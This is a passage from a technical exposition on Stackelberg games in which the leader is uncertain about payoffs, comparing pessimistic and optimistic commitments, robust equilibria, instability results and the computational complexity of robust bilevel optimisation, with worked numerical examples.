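The max-min leader puts 4/9 on Top. The follower then plays Right for every γ in the range, which guarantees her 3.444. (If γ were exactly 0.8, he would be indifferent, so under adverse tie-breaking she would put slightly less than 4/9 on Top.) The max-max leader puts 6/11 on Top, for a best-case payoff of 3.545. Two other leaders ignore the range and use a single estimate of γ. The table shows what each leader earns if γ is actually 1, in which case the best possible payoff is 3.5.

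| Leader | γ she acts on | Probability of Top | Payoff she expects | Payoff she gets | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 0.8 | 0.444 | 3.444 | 3.444 | 0.056 |
| Trusts an estimate of 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.487 | 3.487 | 3.487 | 0.013 |
| Trusts an estimate of 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.512 | 3.512 | 1.512 | 1.988 |
| Max-max | 1.2 | 0.545 | 3.545 | 1.545 | 1.955 |

The two estimates are equally accurate, but the leader loses about 150 times as much with the high one. The low estimate leaves her slightly short of the threshold, while the high one takes her past it, and she then loses about 2 however small the overestimate.

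The follower has little at stake when this happens. At p = 6/11 with γ = 1, Left gives him 0.545 and Right would give him 0.455, so he gains 0.09 by choosing Left, while the leader loses 2. The bound on plausible responses is exact here. Only γ is uncertain, so the ball is an interval of radius 0.2, and the features of Left and Right differ by 1 − p in that one direction. The bound on his loss is 2 × 0.2 × (1 − 6/11) = 0.18, which equals what he would lose by choosing Right at that commitment if γ were 0.8.

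Narrowing the range with more data doesn't protect the max-max leader. If the range is 0.98 to 1.02, she loses 1.995, while the max-min leader loses 0.005. In the previous section, the width of a commitment shrank with the ball. Here the max-max commitment has width 2 however narrow the range is, because some γ in the range makes the follower play Left and another makes him play Right. In a repeated game, the leader would at least see him play Left and learn from it. The max-min commitment has width zero because he answers it with Right for every γ in the range.

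A leader who treats her estimate as exact does no better as the estimate improves, for the same reason. Suppose her estimate of γ is Gaussian around the true value of 1, with a standard error of 0.05. She crosses the edge half the time and loses about 1 on average. With a standard error of 0.005, she would still lose about 1. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (2021) found that noisy observations are a fundamental difficulty in learning these equilibria.

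A safety margin removes most of that loss. If she subtracts 0.1 (two standard errors) from her estimate before computing p, her average loss falls to about 0.07. Subtracting 0.15 lowers it to about 0.04. With a margin of 0.25 she almost never crosses the edge, but her loss is back to about 0.07 because she stays too far from it. Committing pessimistically in this game means using such a margin, with its size set by the radius of the ball.

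A follower who doesn't know γ either would behave differently. If he is cautious and assumes the lowest value, he switches to Left at 4/9 whatever γ actually is, and a leader who knows this loses nothing by stopping there. If he is optimistic and assumes the highest value, like the follower of Liu and colleagues, then 6/11 is the right choice for the leader, although it was a mistake against an informed follower.

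### Two attitudes to two balls

The leader may also be uncertain about her own payoffs, and she can be pessimistic about one ball and optimistic about the other. Suppose that her payoff at Top-Right, which is really 4, could be anything from 3.5 to 4.5. If the follower plays Right, her worst case is 3 + 0.5p and her best case is 3 + 1.5p. If he plays Left, she gets 1 + p for certain.

| Her payoffs | His payoffs | How she values a commitment | Probability of Top | Value |
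|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Pessimistic | Her worst case, at the plausible response that makes it lowest | 4/9 | 3.222 |
| Pessimistic | Optimistic | Her worst case, at the plausible response that makes it highest | 6/11 | 3.273 |
| Optimistic | Pessimistic | Her best case, at the plausible response that makes it lowest | 4/9 | 3.667 |
| Optimistic | Optimistic | Her best case, at the plausible response that makes it highest | 6/11 | 3.818 |

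When both players' payoffs are uncertain, the all-pessimistic value is the max-min value and the all-optimistic value is the max-max value. In this game, the leader's attitude to her own payoffs changes only the payoff she expects, but her attitude to the follower's payoffs determines whether she earns 3.444 or 1.545 when γ is 1 and her payoff from Top-Right is 4.

That split doesn't hold in general. If the leader's payoff at Top-Right could be as low as 2.5, her worst case under Right would be 3 − 0.5p. A leader who was pessimistic about her own payoffs would then play Bottom with certainty, whatever she assumed about the follower's. This would put her well away from the edge even if she weren't trying to avoid it.

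The order of the steps matters when the leader's attitudes to the two players' payoffs differ. A leader who is optimistic about her own payoffs and pessimistic about the follower's, as in the table, may assume a different favourable parameter for each of his responses. If she had to fix one favourable parameter first and then face the response that is worst for her, her value could be lower but never higher.

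### Robust Stackelberg equilibrium

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the follower may choose any action whose payoff is within a tolerance δ of his best, and that he chooses the one that is worst for the leader. Here δ is an amount of payoff, not the failure probability of a confidence ball. A δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium is a commitment that maximises the leader's payoff against such a follower, together with his response to it.

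The leader doesn't have to specify why the follower might deviate. He may misjudge her commitment or fail to find his best action, or she may have his payoffs slightly wrong. Gan and colleagues note that an error of size δ in bounded payoffs makes his response worse than the best one by an amount proportional to δ. For linear rewards, the bound on plausible responses gives the constant of proportionality.

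Their definition counts an action as near-best only if it costs him strictly less than δ. They give a three-row example to show why.

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, −δ | 1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The leader wants Row 2 and the second column, where she earns 1. If she commits to Row 2, the first column gives the follower exactly δ less than his best response. If such an action counted as near-best, her worst case would be 0. She could exclude it by playing Row 1 with a tiny probability, which would give her slightly less than 1. But a smaller probability would always be better, so no commitment would be optimal. Under the strict definition, the first column doesn't count as near-best, so she plays Row 2. Gan and colleagues prove that with this definition a robust equilibrium exists in every finite game for every positive δ. A weak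 Stackelberg equilibrium may not exist, as in the small game with known payoffs.

How much value the leader gives up for this protection depends on how strongly she can influence the follower's choice. Gan and colleagues define the inducibility gap, Δ, as the largest number such that, for each follower action, the leader has a commitment that makes that action better for him than any other by at least Δ. They scale payoffs to between 0 and 1 and prove that, when δ < Δ, the robust value is at most δ/Δ below the strong Stackelberg value.

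The proof builds a commitment that achieves this by mixing two others. Let x\* be the strong equilibrium commitment and b\* the follower's response it relies on, and let z be a commitment under which b\* gives the follower at least Δ more than any other response. The leader puts weight 1 − δ/Δ on x\* and δ/Δ on z. Then b\* beats every alternative by at least δ, so it is the follower's only near-best response. The leader keeps at least a fraction 1 − δ/Δ of her original payoff, and since that payoff is at most 1, she loses at most δ/Δ.

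The small game with γ = 1 fits this closely. The follower prefers Left by 1 if the leader plays Top and Right by 1 if she plays Bottom, so Δ = 1. With tolerance δ, Right is his only near-best response when p is at most (1 − δ)/2, and her robust value is 3.5 − δ/2. At δ = 0.1 she puts 0.45 on Top and gets 3.45, a loss of 0.05. Her payoffs range from 1 to 4, so this loss is about 0.017 on the scale of Gan and colleagues, compared with a bound of 0.1.

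Once δ exceeds 1, no commitment can rule out either response. The leader's worst case is then that the follower plays Left against every commitment, so the best she can do is play Top for 2. The robust value therefore falls continuously from 3.5 to 3 as δ rises to 1, then drops to 2, which is what she could guarantee if he were free to do anything. Gan and colleagues prove that, in general, the value never rises with δ, is continuous below the inducibility gap, and may jump at or above it. If the leader has only two actions, the value is also convex in δ below the gap, so each equal increase in δ lowers it by no more than the one before.

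The robust commitment can be much better for the leader than either the strong equilibrium commitment or a commitment that guards against every response. With δ = 0.1, the robust commitment gives the leader 3.45 in the worst case, compared with 1.5 for the strong equilibrium commitment of 1/2 and 2 for playing Top, which guards against every response. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which both alternatives fall short of the robust commitment by at least a quarter of the payoff scale.

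A fixed tolerance is less exact than a ball. In the uncertain game, an error in γ of up to 0.2 in either direction changes the follower's payoffs by up to 0.2, so a leader who used δ = 0.2 would play Top with probability p = 0.4 and guarantee 3.4. The max-min leader guarantees 3.444, because she accounts for the fact that an error at Bottom-Right matters less the less often she plays Bottom. The norm in the bound gives a tolerance of 0.2(1 − p), which recovers her answer. The fixed tolerance covers more kinds of mistake, but here it lowers the leader's guarantee by 0.044.

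### Most mixed commitments sit on an edge

The small game illustrates a general result. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium unstable if, at the leader's commitment, the follower has another best response that gives the leader strictly less. They prove that in almost all finite games the optimal commitment is unique and is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have probability zero when every payoff is drawn from a continuous distribution. If only the leader's payoffs are random and the follower's are fixed, a mixed optimal commitment is still unstable with probability one, but a pure one can be stable or unstable.

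The proof divides the leader's possible commitments into regions, one for each follower action that could be a best response. The leader's payoff is linear within each region. Suppose her optimal commitment is mixed and the follower has only one best response to it. Then she could shift a little probability in either direction between two of the actions she mixes without leaving the region. Neither shift can raise her payoff, so by linearity both leave it unchanged, and the optimum is not unique. A unique mixed optimum must therefore lie on a border between regions, where the follower has at least two best responses. Her payoffs from those responses are different weighted sums of random numbers, so they are equal only by coincidence.

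Bulinski and colleagues illustrate this with a two-by-two game in which the follower has the same payoffs as in the small game with γ = 1. The leader's optimum is at Top, at Bottom or at an even mixture. The even mixture is stable only if her two payoffs in the Left column have the same sum as her two payoffs in the Right column. In the small game the sums are 3 and 7, and her payoff drops by half the difference, 2, at the edge.

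The problem is common in this example. If the leader's four payoffs are independent and uniform over the same range, the even mixture is optimal with probability 19/48, or about 40 per cent. In all of those games, apart from cases of probability zero, the follower is indifferent between two responses, one of which gives the leader a lower payoff.

The drop could still be small. Bulinski and colleagues show that if her payoffs are uniform between −W and W, the probability of a mixed optimum with a drop of at most a fixed size shrinks in proportion to 1/W. Negligible drops are therefore rare when payoffs vary widely, but the paper cautions that this doesn't make the drop large with high probability.

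Real games have structure that random payoffs lack, so they can be exceptions to the theorem. In a zero-sum game, every strong Stackelberg equilibrium is stable, because whenever the follower is indifferent between two responses, the leader is too. In the linear model, a few weights determine all of the payoffs, but the last step of the proof still works. At a given border, the leader's payoffs from two tied responses differ by θ_A · (φ(x, b) − φ(x, b′)), which is nonzero for almost every θ_A unless the two responses have the same features.

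According to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), if a pure commitment is optimal for the leader in a non-degenerate game, then that commitment and the follower's best response form a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Otherwise another row would give her a higher payoff against the same response, and she could do better by mixing in a little of that row without changing his response. So when commitment gives the leader a higher payoff than every Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, her optimal commitment must be mixed. In almost all games it is then unstable, so it requires precise knowledge of the follower's payoffs.

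### Securing the favourable response

The standard defence of favourable tie-breaking is that the leader can induce the follower to break the tie in her favour. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, defines inducible responses in a way that also covers followers who mix. A response is inducible at a commitment if it is the unique best response there, or if commitments arbitrarily close to that one have unique best responses arbitrarily close to the response. In the small game with known payoffs, Right is inducible at p = 1/2 because the follower strictly prefers it at every lower p.

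When a small change to the leader's commitment is enough to break the follower's tie in her favour, the choice between the two tie-breaking rules has almost no effect on what she can earn. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that her equilibrium payoffs form an interval, which in generic games is a single point. This is compatible with the instability theorem. In almost all games, the highest payoff she can reach or approach is the same under both rules, but the commitment that attains it under the favourable rule may leave the follower indifferent. Under the unfavourable rule, she then has to use a nearby commitment instead.

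Sometimes the leader can't break the follower's tie with a small change in commitment. The firm that sells whole units can't make slightly fewer than four, so it can't make the follower strictly prefer one unit to two. Bulinski and colleagues mention a similar problem in security games, where limits on the possible patrols can prevent the defender from making a small adjustment. The follower may also have two actions that always pay him the same but pay the leader differently. No commitment can make him strictly prefer one of these to the other, so the inducibility gap is at most zero.

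Sinha gives a less obvious failure. The follower earns 1 for matching the leader's action and 0 otherwise. The weather is good or bad with equal probability. One of the follower's actions gives the leader 1 in good weather and 0 in bad, and the other does the reverse. She dislikes risk, so she would like him to mix the two evenly, which gives her 1/2 in any weather. He is willing to do that only if she mixes evenly too. At every other commitment he strictly prefers one action, so she cannot bring his response close to an even mixture by committing to a nearby strategy.

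Even when the leader can induce the favourable response, she has to change her commitment by more if she doesn't know the follower's payoffs. An arbitrarily small change is not enough, because the response must be best for the follower at every parameter in the ball. In the uncertain game, she has to move from 1/2 down to 4/9. The required change shrinks as she learns more, and the max-min commitments rise from 4/9 towards 1/2 as the range of γ closes in on 1. But at exactly 1/2, with γ known to be 1, a leader who assumes adverse tie-breaking values the commitment at only 1.5, so the limit of the pessimistic solutions is not itself a pessimistic solution. Caruso and colleagues study this problem in general.

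Caruso and colleagues show that a limit of optimistic solutions may also fail to be an optimistic solution. They study a more permissive concept, the lower Stackelberg equilibrium, which is a commitment and a best response to it that together give the leader at least her pessimistic value. Limits of pessimistic and optimistic solutions are lower Stackelberg equilibria under mild assumptions, and so is the even mixture with Right as the follower's response.

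### When there is no edge

The edge exists because the follower's response jumps. If he has a unique best response that changes continuously with the commitment and with his payoffs, the leader loses little from a small error about his payoffs. For example, suppose the two firms can make fractional quantities, the leader makes x units, and the follower's unit cost is c instead of 3. His best response is to make (10 − c − x)/2 units, and her profit is x(4 + c − x)/2. If she knows only that c lies between 2.8 and 3.2, the pessimist makes 3.4 units and the optimist 3.6. If c is really 3, both earn 6.12, which is 0.005 less than the best possible profit of 6.125. The uncertainty about the follower's unit cost is as large here as the uncertainty about his payoff at Bottom-Right in the small game, where the optimist lost almost 2.

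A follower who only nearly maximises can hurt the leader more than this. Yu shows that if his payoff falls off at least as fast as μ times the squared distance from his unique best response, then every response that gives him within ε of his maximum payoff lies within √(ε/μ) of the best one. If the leader's payoff changes by at most L per unit of his action, the gap between her best and worst outcomes is at most 2L√(ε/μ). For the two firms, μ is 1 and L is her output. At x = 3.5, a follower who gives up as much as 0.01 of profit can move hers by up to 0.35 in either direction. The gap goes to zero as ε does, but much more slowly.

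Having finitely many actions needn't cause a jump if the follower has his own reasons to mix. In Sinha's model, he is averse to risks that neither player controls, such as the weather, so he may prefer a mixture to any single action. Sinha proves that the follower's response is unique and continuous under two conditions. He must strictly gain from mixing two options whose payoff difference varies across states, and no two mixtures of his tied actions may give him the same payoff in every state. The weather example violates the second condition, because at the leader's even mixture everything he could do gives him a payoff of 1/2.

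The follower's mistakes can also smooth the edge. Gan and colleagues describe quantal response models, in which the follower chooses better actions more often but not always. Suppose that in the small game he plays Right with probability 1/(1 + e^{10(2p − 1)}), which is 1/2 when the two actions give him equal payoffs and approaches 0 or 1 as the difference grows. The leader's payoff is then a smooth function of p, with a maximum of 3.27 at p = 0.32. She stays well below 1/2 even without pessimism, because he would often choose Left if she came close. If he made fewer mistakes, the curve would be steeper and she would have less room for error about his payoffs.

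The leader's payoff can also be continuous when the follower's response is not. This happens when the tied responses give her equal payoffs at the border, as in a zero-sum game. It also happens when the two players have identical payoffs, since a response that lowers his payoff by 0.01 then lowers hers by the same amount.

The optimal commitment may also be far from any border. Suppose that Bottom-Right paid the leader 5 instead of 3. Her best commitment would be Bottom for certain, and the follower would prefer Right to Left by γ, which is at least 0.8. Both the max-min and the max-max leader would then choose Bottom. In general, if the follower's best response under the estimate beats every other action by more than r times the dual norm of the difference in their features, it is his only plausible response. At a pure and stable optimum, the ball eventually becomes small enough to meet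 this condition. After that, the two leaders can disagree about the value of that commitment only because of uncertainty about the leader's own payoffs. At a mixed and unstable optimum, the follower's margin is zero, so no ball with a positive radius is small enough.

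## The nested optimisation problems and how they are solved

A leader who is unsure of both players' payoffs faces a problem with three levels. She chooses a commitment x. Then "nature", a stand-in for whatever makes one set of parameters the true one, picks θ_A for her payoffs and θ_B for the follower's. Last, the follower sees x and chooses b, knowing his own payoffs. A pessimistic leader treats nature as hostile and solves

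maximise over x [ minimum over θ_A and θ_B in their balls of θ_A · φ(x, b) ], where b maximises θ_B · φ(x, b).

An optimistic leader assumes nature will act in its favour, so it replaces the minimum with a maximum. *A Survey on Bilevel Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt, 2023) uses the same order of leader, uncertainty and follower, and adds the tie-breaking rule as one more step.

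For a given x and b, the leader's payoff is linear in θ_A, so its worst and best cases over θ_A are the estimated payoff minus or plus the radius times the dual norm. There is no such formula for θ_B, because it affects her payoff only through b, which can change discontinuously as θ_B varies.

Checking only the extreme values of θ_B isn't enough either. *Robust Bilevel Optimization with a Wait-and-See Follower* (Lefebvre and Thürauf, 2026) gives an example in which the leader sets x between −1 and 1, nature sets u between −2 and 2, and the follower's best response is always |x + u|, which the leader wants to be large. If she checked only u = −2 and u = 2, she would think that x = 0 guarantees her 2. But whatever x she chooses, nature can set u = −x, which is inside the range, and she gets 0.

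For a similar reason, if a leader has a finite list of possible parameters, adding the values between them can change her problem. The thesis *Computational complexity of robust bilevel optimization problems* finds that it usually does. Suppose the follower's actions have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), and his weights are either (1, 0) or (0, 1). He then never picks the third action. If the weights could also be (0.5, 0.5), he would pick it, and it might be the worst action for the leader.

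### When the leader knows how the follower will respond

Suppose first that the leader knows θ_B and the follower has n actions. The commitments he answers with b form one of the regions described earlier, and its sides are flat because the conditions θ_B · φ(x, b) ≥ θ_B · φ(x, b′) are linear in her probabilities. If she also knows her own payoffs, she can find the best commitment in each region with a linear programme, which has a linear objective and linear constraints. She solves n programmes, one per response, and keeps the best result. In the small game she solves two, one for Right and one for Left.

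A pessimist who is unsure of her own payoffs subtracts the penalty. With an ellipsoidal ball, her problem in the region of b is to

maximise θ̂_A · φ(x, b) − r t, subject to ‖V^(−1/2) φ(x, b)‖ ≤ t.

The constraint keeps a vector's length below a number t, and the points that satisfy it form a cone, so the problem is a second-order cone programme. The objective is concave, so any local maximum is also the global maximum, and standard solvers find it efficiently. After the 123 rounds in the small game, the programme for Right gives the max-min value of 2.35 found earlier, and the programme for Left gives −6.87 at p = 1/2.

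An optimist adds the penalty instead, and the sum is convex. A convex function can have a local peak at every corner of the region, so a solver that climbs from one starting point may stop at the wrong corner. The small game has only four corners to check, the two ends of each region, and playing Top with certainty has the highest best case.

A corner never mixes more than n of the leader's actions, because the region has only n − 1 sides besides the limits on the probabilities. If the follower has two actions (n = 2) and the leader has a thousand, each region has at most about 500,000 candidates, and a computer can check them all. When both players have many actions, the number of corners can grow exponentially. Finding the longest vector in a flat-sided region is NP-hard, so an algorithm that always did it quickly would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

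The optimist's problem becomes easy if the ball is the diamond from the earlier comparison of shapes, which limits the sum of the absolute errors, Σ|θ_i − θ̂_i| ≤ r. With d parameters, the diamond has only 2d corners, each of which moves one parameter up or down by r. For a given commitment, the leader's payoff is linear in θ, so it is highest at one of these corners. Because the optimist maximises over both θ and the commitment, she can fix a corner first and then find the best commitment for it with a linear programme. Doing this for every corner takes 2d linear programmes per follower response. A cube has 2^d corners, so with 20 parameters this method would need over a million programmes per response instead of 40.

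A pessimistic leader can't swap the maximisation and minimisation, because a maximum of minimums generally differs from a minimum of maximums. She can instead solve a single linear programme that maximises t subject to her payoff being at least t at all 2d corners.

Replacing the ellipsoid obtained from the data with a diamond that contains it raises the optimistic leader's estimates. The diamond must extend √d times as far along each axis, which is twice as far in the small game because it has four parameters. When the follower answers with Right, the best-case value of the even mixture rises from 4.49 to 5.35. The best-case value of Top rises from 9.72 to 19.44.

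### When the regions are uncertain too

If the leader doesn't know θ_B, she doesn't know where one region ends and the next begins. She can still be certain of the response b at any commitment that passes the test from the previous section:

θ̂_B · (φ(x, b) − φ(x, b′)) ≥ r_B ‖φ(x, b) − φ(x, b′)‖\* for every b′ other than b.

At exact equality the follower could still be indifferent, and a tiny extra margin rules that out. With an ellipsoidal ball this is another cone constraint, so the commitments that satisfy it form a convex set. In the game where γ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the constraints give the same two thresholds as before, with Right certain up to p = 4/9 and Left certain from p = 6/11.

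The pessimist can add these constraints to her n cone programmes and get a valid guarantee. In this game it is the max-min value, but in others it can be far below the best she can guarantee, because the constraints rule out every commitment with more than one plausible response. For example, one action might give her 9 or 10, depending on which of two responses the follower picks, while every commitment with only one plausible response gives her 3.

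To consider such commitments, the leader has to choose a set of responses to accept, exclude the others, and maximise her worst payoff over the accepted ones. There are 2^n − 1 such sets, more than a million if n is 20. Excluding a response is also difficult. A response is implausible if the follower has a better action at every parameter in the ball, but the better action may differ from one parameter to the next. A cone constraint can only require that one particular action beats the response throughout the ball. No single action does that to the third action in the earlier example, with features (0.45, 0.45), so a leader who relied on cone constraints would guard against it unnecessarily.

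The optimistic leader looks for a commitment x and a parameter θ_B that make a favourable response b the follower's best response. Both x and θ_B are unknowns in the product θ_B · φ(x, b), so the set of pairs (x, θ_B) that satisfy this condition is not convex in general.

Both problems are simpler if each of the follower's payoffs lies in its own interval, independently of the others. A response is then plausible exactly when it is best with its own payoffs at their highest and all the others at their lowest. This condition is linear in x, so an optimist who knows her own payoffs again solves one linear programme per response. The pessimist still has to choose which responses to exclude, and a mixed-integer programme, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1, can represent those choices. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (Kroer, Farina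 and Sandholm, 2017) does this for games with several moves, with an interval for the follower's payoff at each possible ending. Its programme has the same asymptotic size as the one for known payoffs, but solving a mixed-integer programme can take exponential time in either case.

### How hard the pessimist's problem is

According to Gan and colleagues, Letchford and co-authors had already proved that computing the leader's best commitment is NP-hard when she is uncertain about the follower's payoffs. Gan and colleagues study a robust Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the follower may choose any action whose payoff is within δ of his best. They prove that, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and n follower actions, it is NP-hard even to find a commitment whose guaranteed payoff to the leader is within 1/(2n) of the best possible.

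The proof turns a puzzle into a game. The puzzle gives 3k elements and a list of triples of them, and asks whether some k of the triples cover every element exactly once. Each triple is an action for the leader. The follower has three kinds of action:

- A safe action, which is always within δ of his best and pays the leader 1/k.
- One action per element, which pays her nothing. It is within δ of his best unless she puts a total probability of almost 1/k on the triples that contain the element.
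- One action per triple, which pays her only the probability she puts on that triple. It is within δ of his best once that probability is more than negligible.

The leader must therefore play each triple with either almost zero or a large probability. If an exact cover exists, she guarantees a payoff of 1/k by playing each of its k triples with probability 1/k. Otherwise, she can guarantee only slightly more than half that. Deciding whether an exact cover exists is NP-hard, so computing her guaranteed payoff accurately enough to distinguish the two cases is also NP-hard.

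The result concerns games with many follower actions. When there are few, Gan and colleagues find the exact answer by splitting the leader's commitments according to which responses are near-best, which of these is best for the follower and which is worst for the leader. They then solve one linear programme for each piece. Ten follower actions give at most 28,160 pieces, which is manageable, but this maximum more than doubles with each additional action.

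They also give an approximation method that scales better in theory. It starts from a grid of commitments whose probabilities are multiples of 1/k, where k is about log(2n)/(2ε²). For every commitment, some grid point gives the leader a payoff within ε of the commitment's against each response. But the follower may respond differently to a commitment and to its nearest grid point, so the method also searches around each grid point. It sets a target payoff, marks the responses that fall short of it, and uses linear programmes to look for a nearby commitment that makes some unmarked response at least δ better for the follower than every marked one. The running time grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. With ten actions each and ε = 0.1, the grid has about 10¹⁴ points, so the exact method is far quicker. Gan and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial-time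 method exists for each fixed ε.

If δ is below the inducibility gap Δ, the leader can efficiently compute the mixture described in the previous section, which comes within δ/Δ of the best guarantee. The hard games are those where Δ is small compared with δ.

Problems can be harder still when the follower has too many responses to list. When nothing is uncertain and both players' problems are linear, the leader's problem is in the class NP, which means a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming* (2026) proves this by requiring the follower's response to be at least as good as every alternative and treating the alternatives as uncertain parameters.

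Buchheim, Henke and Hommelsheim (2021), in *On the Complexity of Robust Bilevel Optimization With Uncertain Follower's Objective*, study a leader who makes yes-or-no choices and a follower who then solves a linear programme. They show that if each weight in the follower's objective can lie anywhere in an interval, the leader's problem can be Σ₂ᵖ-hard, one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Even computing the leader's worst-case payoff from a single commitment can be NP-hard.

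In their proof, the follower sets each of his variables between 0 and 1, and nature gives each variable a weight between −1 and 1. He chooses 1 if the weight is positive and 0 if it is negative, so nature can make him choose any combination of 0s and 1s. The leader must then determine whether she has a choice that works against every such combination, and even a proposed answer is hard to check.

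If the leader instead has a finite list of the follower's possible objectives, she can solve his problem for each one, and the robust problem is no harder than the hardest problems in NP. Buchheim and colleagues point out that the pattern is reversed in ordinary robust optimisation, where intervals in the objective add no difficulty but finite lists often do.

Ellipsoidal uncertainty can also make the leader's problem hard. In *The robust bilevel continuous knapsack problem with uncertain coefficients* (2019), Buchheim and Henke study a leader who sets the capacity of a knapsack and a follower who fills it according to his own valuations. The problem is solvable in polynomial time if she knows his valuations or if each lies in an interval, but it is NP-hard if they lie in an ellipsoid. In a game with a short list of responses, evaluating one commitment against an ellipsoid is easy, because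 a small cone programme for each response can check whether any θ_B in the ellipsoid makes that response best. The hard part is then searching over commitments.

### When the follower chooses from a continuum

A follower's best response can jump even when his actions are continuous. In an example from *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025), the leader picks any number x, and the follower picks y between 0 and 1 and earns x times y. He picks 0 if x is negative and 1 if it is positive. The leader wants to minimise |x| + y, so she would like x = 0, but there he is indifferent between all his actions and her cost could be anything from 0 to 1.

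If the follower's problem is concave, the leader can replace it with its Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. Suppose he maximises f(x, b) subject to constraints g_i(b) ≥ 0. The conditions introduce a multiplier λ_i for each constraint and require that

∇f + Σ λ_i ∇g_i = 0, g_i(b) ≥ 0, λ_i ≥ 0, and λ_i g_i(b) = 0,

where the gradients are with respect to b. The leader then maximises over x, b and λ together, and her two-level problem becomes a single one.

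In the two-firm example with fractional quantities, the follower earns b(7 − x − b), where x is the leader's output and b is his own, and he can't produce a negative quantity. His best response satisfies 7 − x − 2b + λ = 0, b ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0 and λb = 0, where λ is the multiplier on b ≥ 0. If λ = 0, he produces (7 − x)/2 units, and the leader's best output is 3.5, which gives her a profit of 6.125. If b = 0, then x is at least 7 and she earns nothing or makes a loss.

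The last condition makes the problem hard to compute. For each constraint, either the multiplier or the slack must be zero, so with k constraints there can be 2^k combinations to search. Liu and colleagues also note that the method assumes the follower's problem is convex, since otherwise the conditions can also hold at responses that are not his best. It also assumes Slater's condition, which requires some action that strictly satisfies every constraint.

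Gradient methods avoid the combinations by improving the commitment in small steps. They require the follower's best response to change smoothly with the commitment, and they must include that change in the gradient. In the example, the follower cuts his output by half a unit for each extra unit the leader makes. At x = 3 he makes 2 units. If his output stayed fixed, the leader's profit would change at a rate of −1 as she increased her output, so she would cut back. His reduction adds 1.5 to that rate, so the true rate is +0.5 and she should make more.

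Proofs that gradient methods converge often assume the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which says that the squared slope of the follower's payoff is at least a fixed multiple of the gap between that payoff and its maximum. Liu and colleagues note that this condition is weaker than strong convexity but fails even for the simple function b⁴, which is too flat near its minimum. The proofs also tend to assume that the follower can choose any real number, but a follower who chooses probabilities is constrained. Even when these methods converge, they may reach a commitment that is only locally best.

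### Adding parameters one at a time

The KKT conditions describe the follower's response to one value of θ_B. An optimistic leader can treat θ_B as another of her own variables, although this introduces products of unknowns. A pessimistic leader needs a separate copy of the conditions for each of the infinitely many values in the ball.

For a follower who decides after the uncertainty has resolved, Lefebvre and Thürauf use column-and-constraint generation, which adds the copies only as they are needed. The leader starts with a few parameters and finds her best commitment against those alone. Its value against them is at least the true max-min value, because she has ignored the rest. She then searches the whole set for the parameter that is worst for that commitment, and her payoff there is what the commitment guarantees. If the two values are within a tolerance ε, she stops. Otherwise she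 adds the parameter to her list and repeats the process.

*Two-stage robust bilevel optimization model for facility location considering operational service level* (2026) names a 2023 thesis by Xu as the only earlier source of a general exact method for such problems. Xu showed that some of the commitments the method generates converge to a near-optimal one. Lefebvre and Thürauf use the same method and prove that it stops after finitely many steps for any positive ε if the parameter set has flat sides and the follower's problem is linear. They also prove that it finds the exact answer if the parameter set or the leader's set of choices is finite. A leader whose parameter set is an ellipsoid would have to enclose it in a flat-sided set to use the finite-stopping result.

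Their main results concern a follower whose objective the leader knows but whose constraints are uncertain, such as a retailer with an unknown storage capacity. The game with γ between 0.8 and 1.2 shows what can go wrong when the follower's payoffs are uncertain instead. Suppose the leader starts with γ = 1, chooses p = 1/2 and expects 3.5. Any γ below 1 makes the follower switch to Left and gives her 1.5, so the search for the worst γ may return any of these values. If it returns 0.8, she moves to 4/9, the two numbers both equal 3.444, and the search ends. If it returns 0.99, she moves only to 0.497, where any γ below 0.99 is again equally bad, and she may keep taking small steps without ever reaching 4/9.

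The proof of finite termination rules this out by showing that, for each parameter, the leader's payoff changes gradually with her commitment. That property fails at an edge. The proof doesn't need the property when there are finitely many commitments, and Lefebvre and Thürauf note that their result then extends to uncertain follower payoffs, provided that a worst parameter exists for each commitment. They also cite a 2025 paper by Kis and co-authors on uncertain follower objectives, which gives an approximation method and proves that the problem is hard for the class above NP.

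### Solving the game on a sphere

Liu and colleagues avoid the nested search by mapping the game onto a sphere, where the leader picks a longitude and the follower a latitude. On the sphere, a payoff θ · φ(a, b) is highest at the point with the smallest angle to θ. The follower's best response is therefore the point on the leader's meridian closest to the direction of θ_B, and the leader looks for the meridian on which that point is closest to the direction of θ_A. Liu and colleagues call their algorithm for this Geodesic Isoplanar Subspace Alignment (GISA).

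1. Before play, the leader trains a neural network that maps pairs of actions to points on the sphere and also works in reverse. The training spreads the points out and penalises maps in which a small change of action moves the point a long way.
2. She starts with random estimates of θ_A and θ_B.
3. In each round, she turns the confidence ball into a cap on the sphere around her estimate of θ_A. If the angle between the two estimates is less than twice the radius, she picks a random point on the edge of the cap.
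4. If the angle is larger, she picks the point in the cap that is closest to the estimate of θ_B.
5. The follower picks the point on her meridian that is closest to the estimate of θ_B.
6. The network turns this point back into two actions. Both players receive their payoffs, and regularised least squares updates both estimates.

GISA computes neither the max-min nor the max-max value. The radius only determines when the leader explores and how much she favours the follower's interests. The leader must observe the follower's payoffs as well as her own. In step 5, the follower acts on the shared estimate, not on private knowledge of θ_B.

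The method also assumes that payoffs are linear in the network's features. Liu and colleagues argue that if a payoff is linear in one smooth, invertible feature map, it is linear in any other with enough dimensions. But they take the new weights from the derivative of the map between the two, and that derivative varies from point to point unless the map is linear. A linear payoff has only one peak on the whole sphere, so a payoff with two separate peaks cannot be linear there. Training can't correct for this because it never uses the payoffs.

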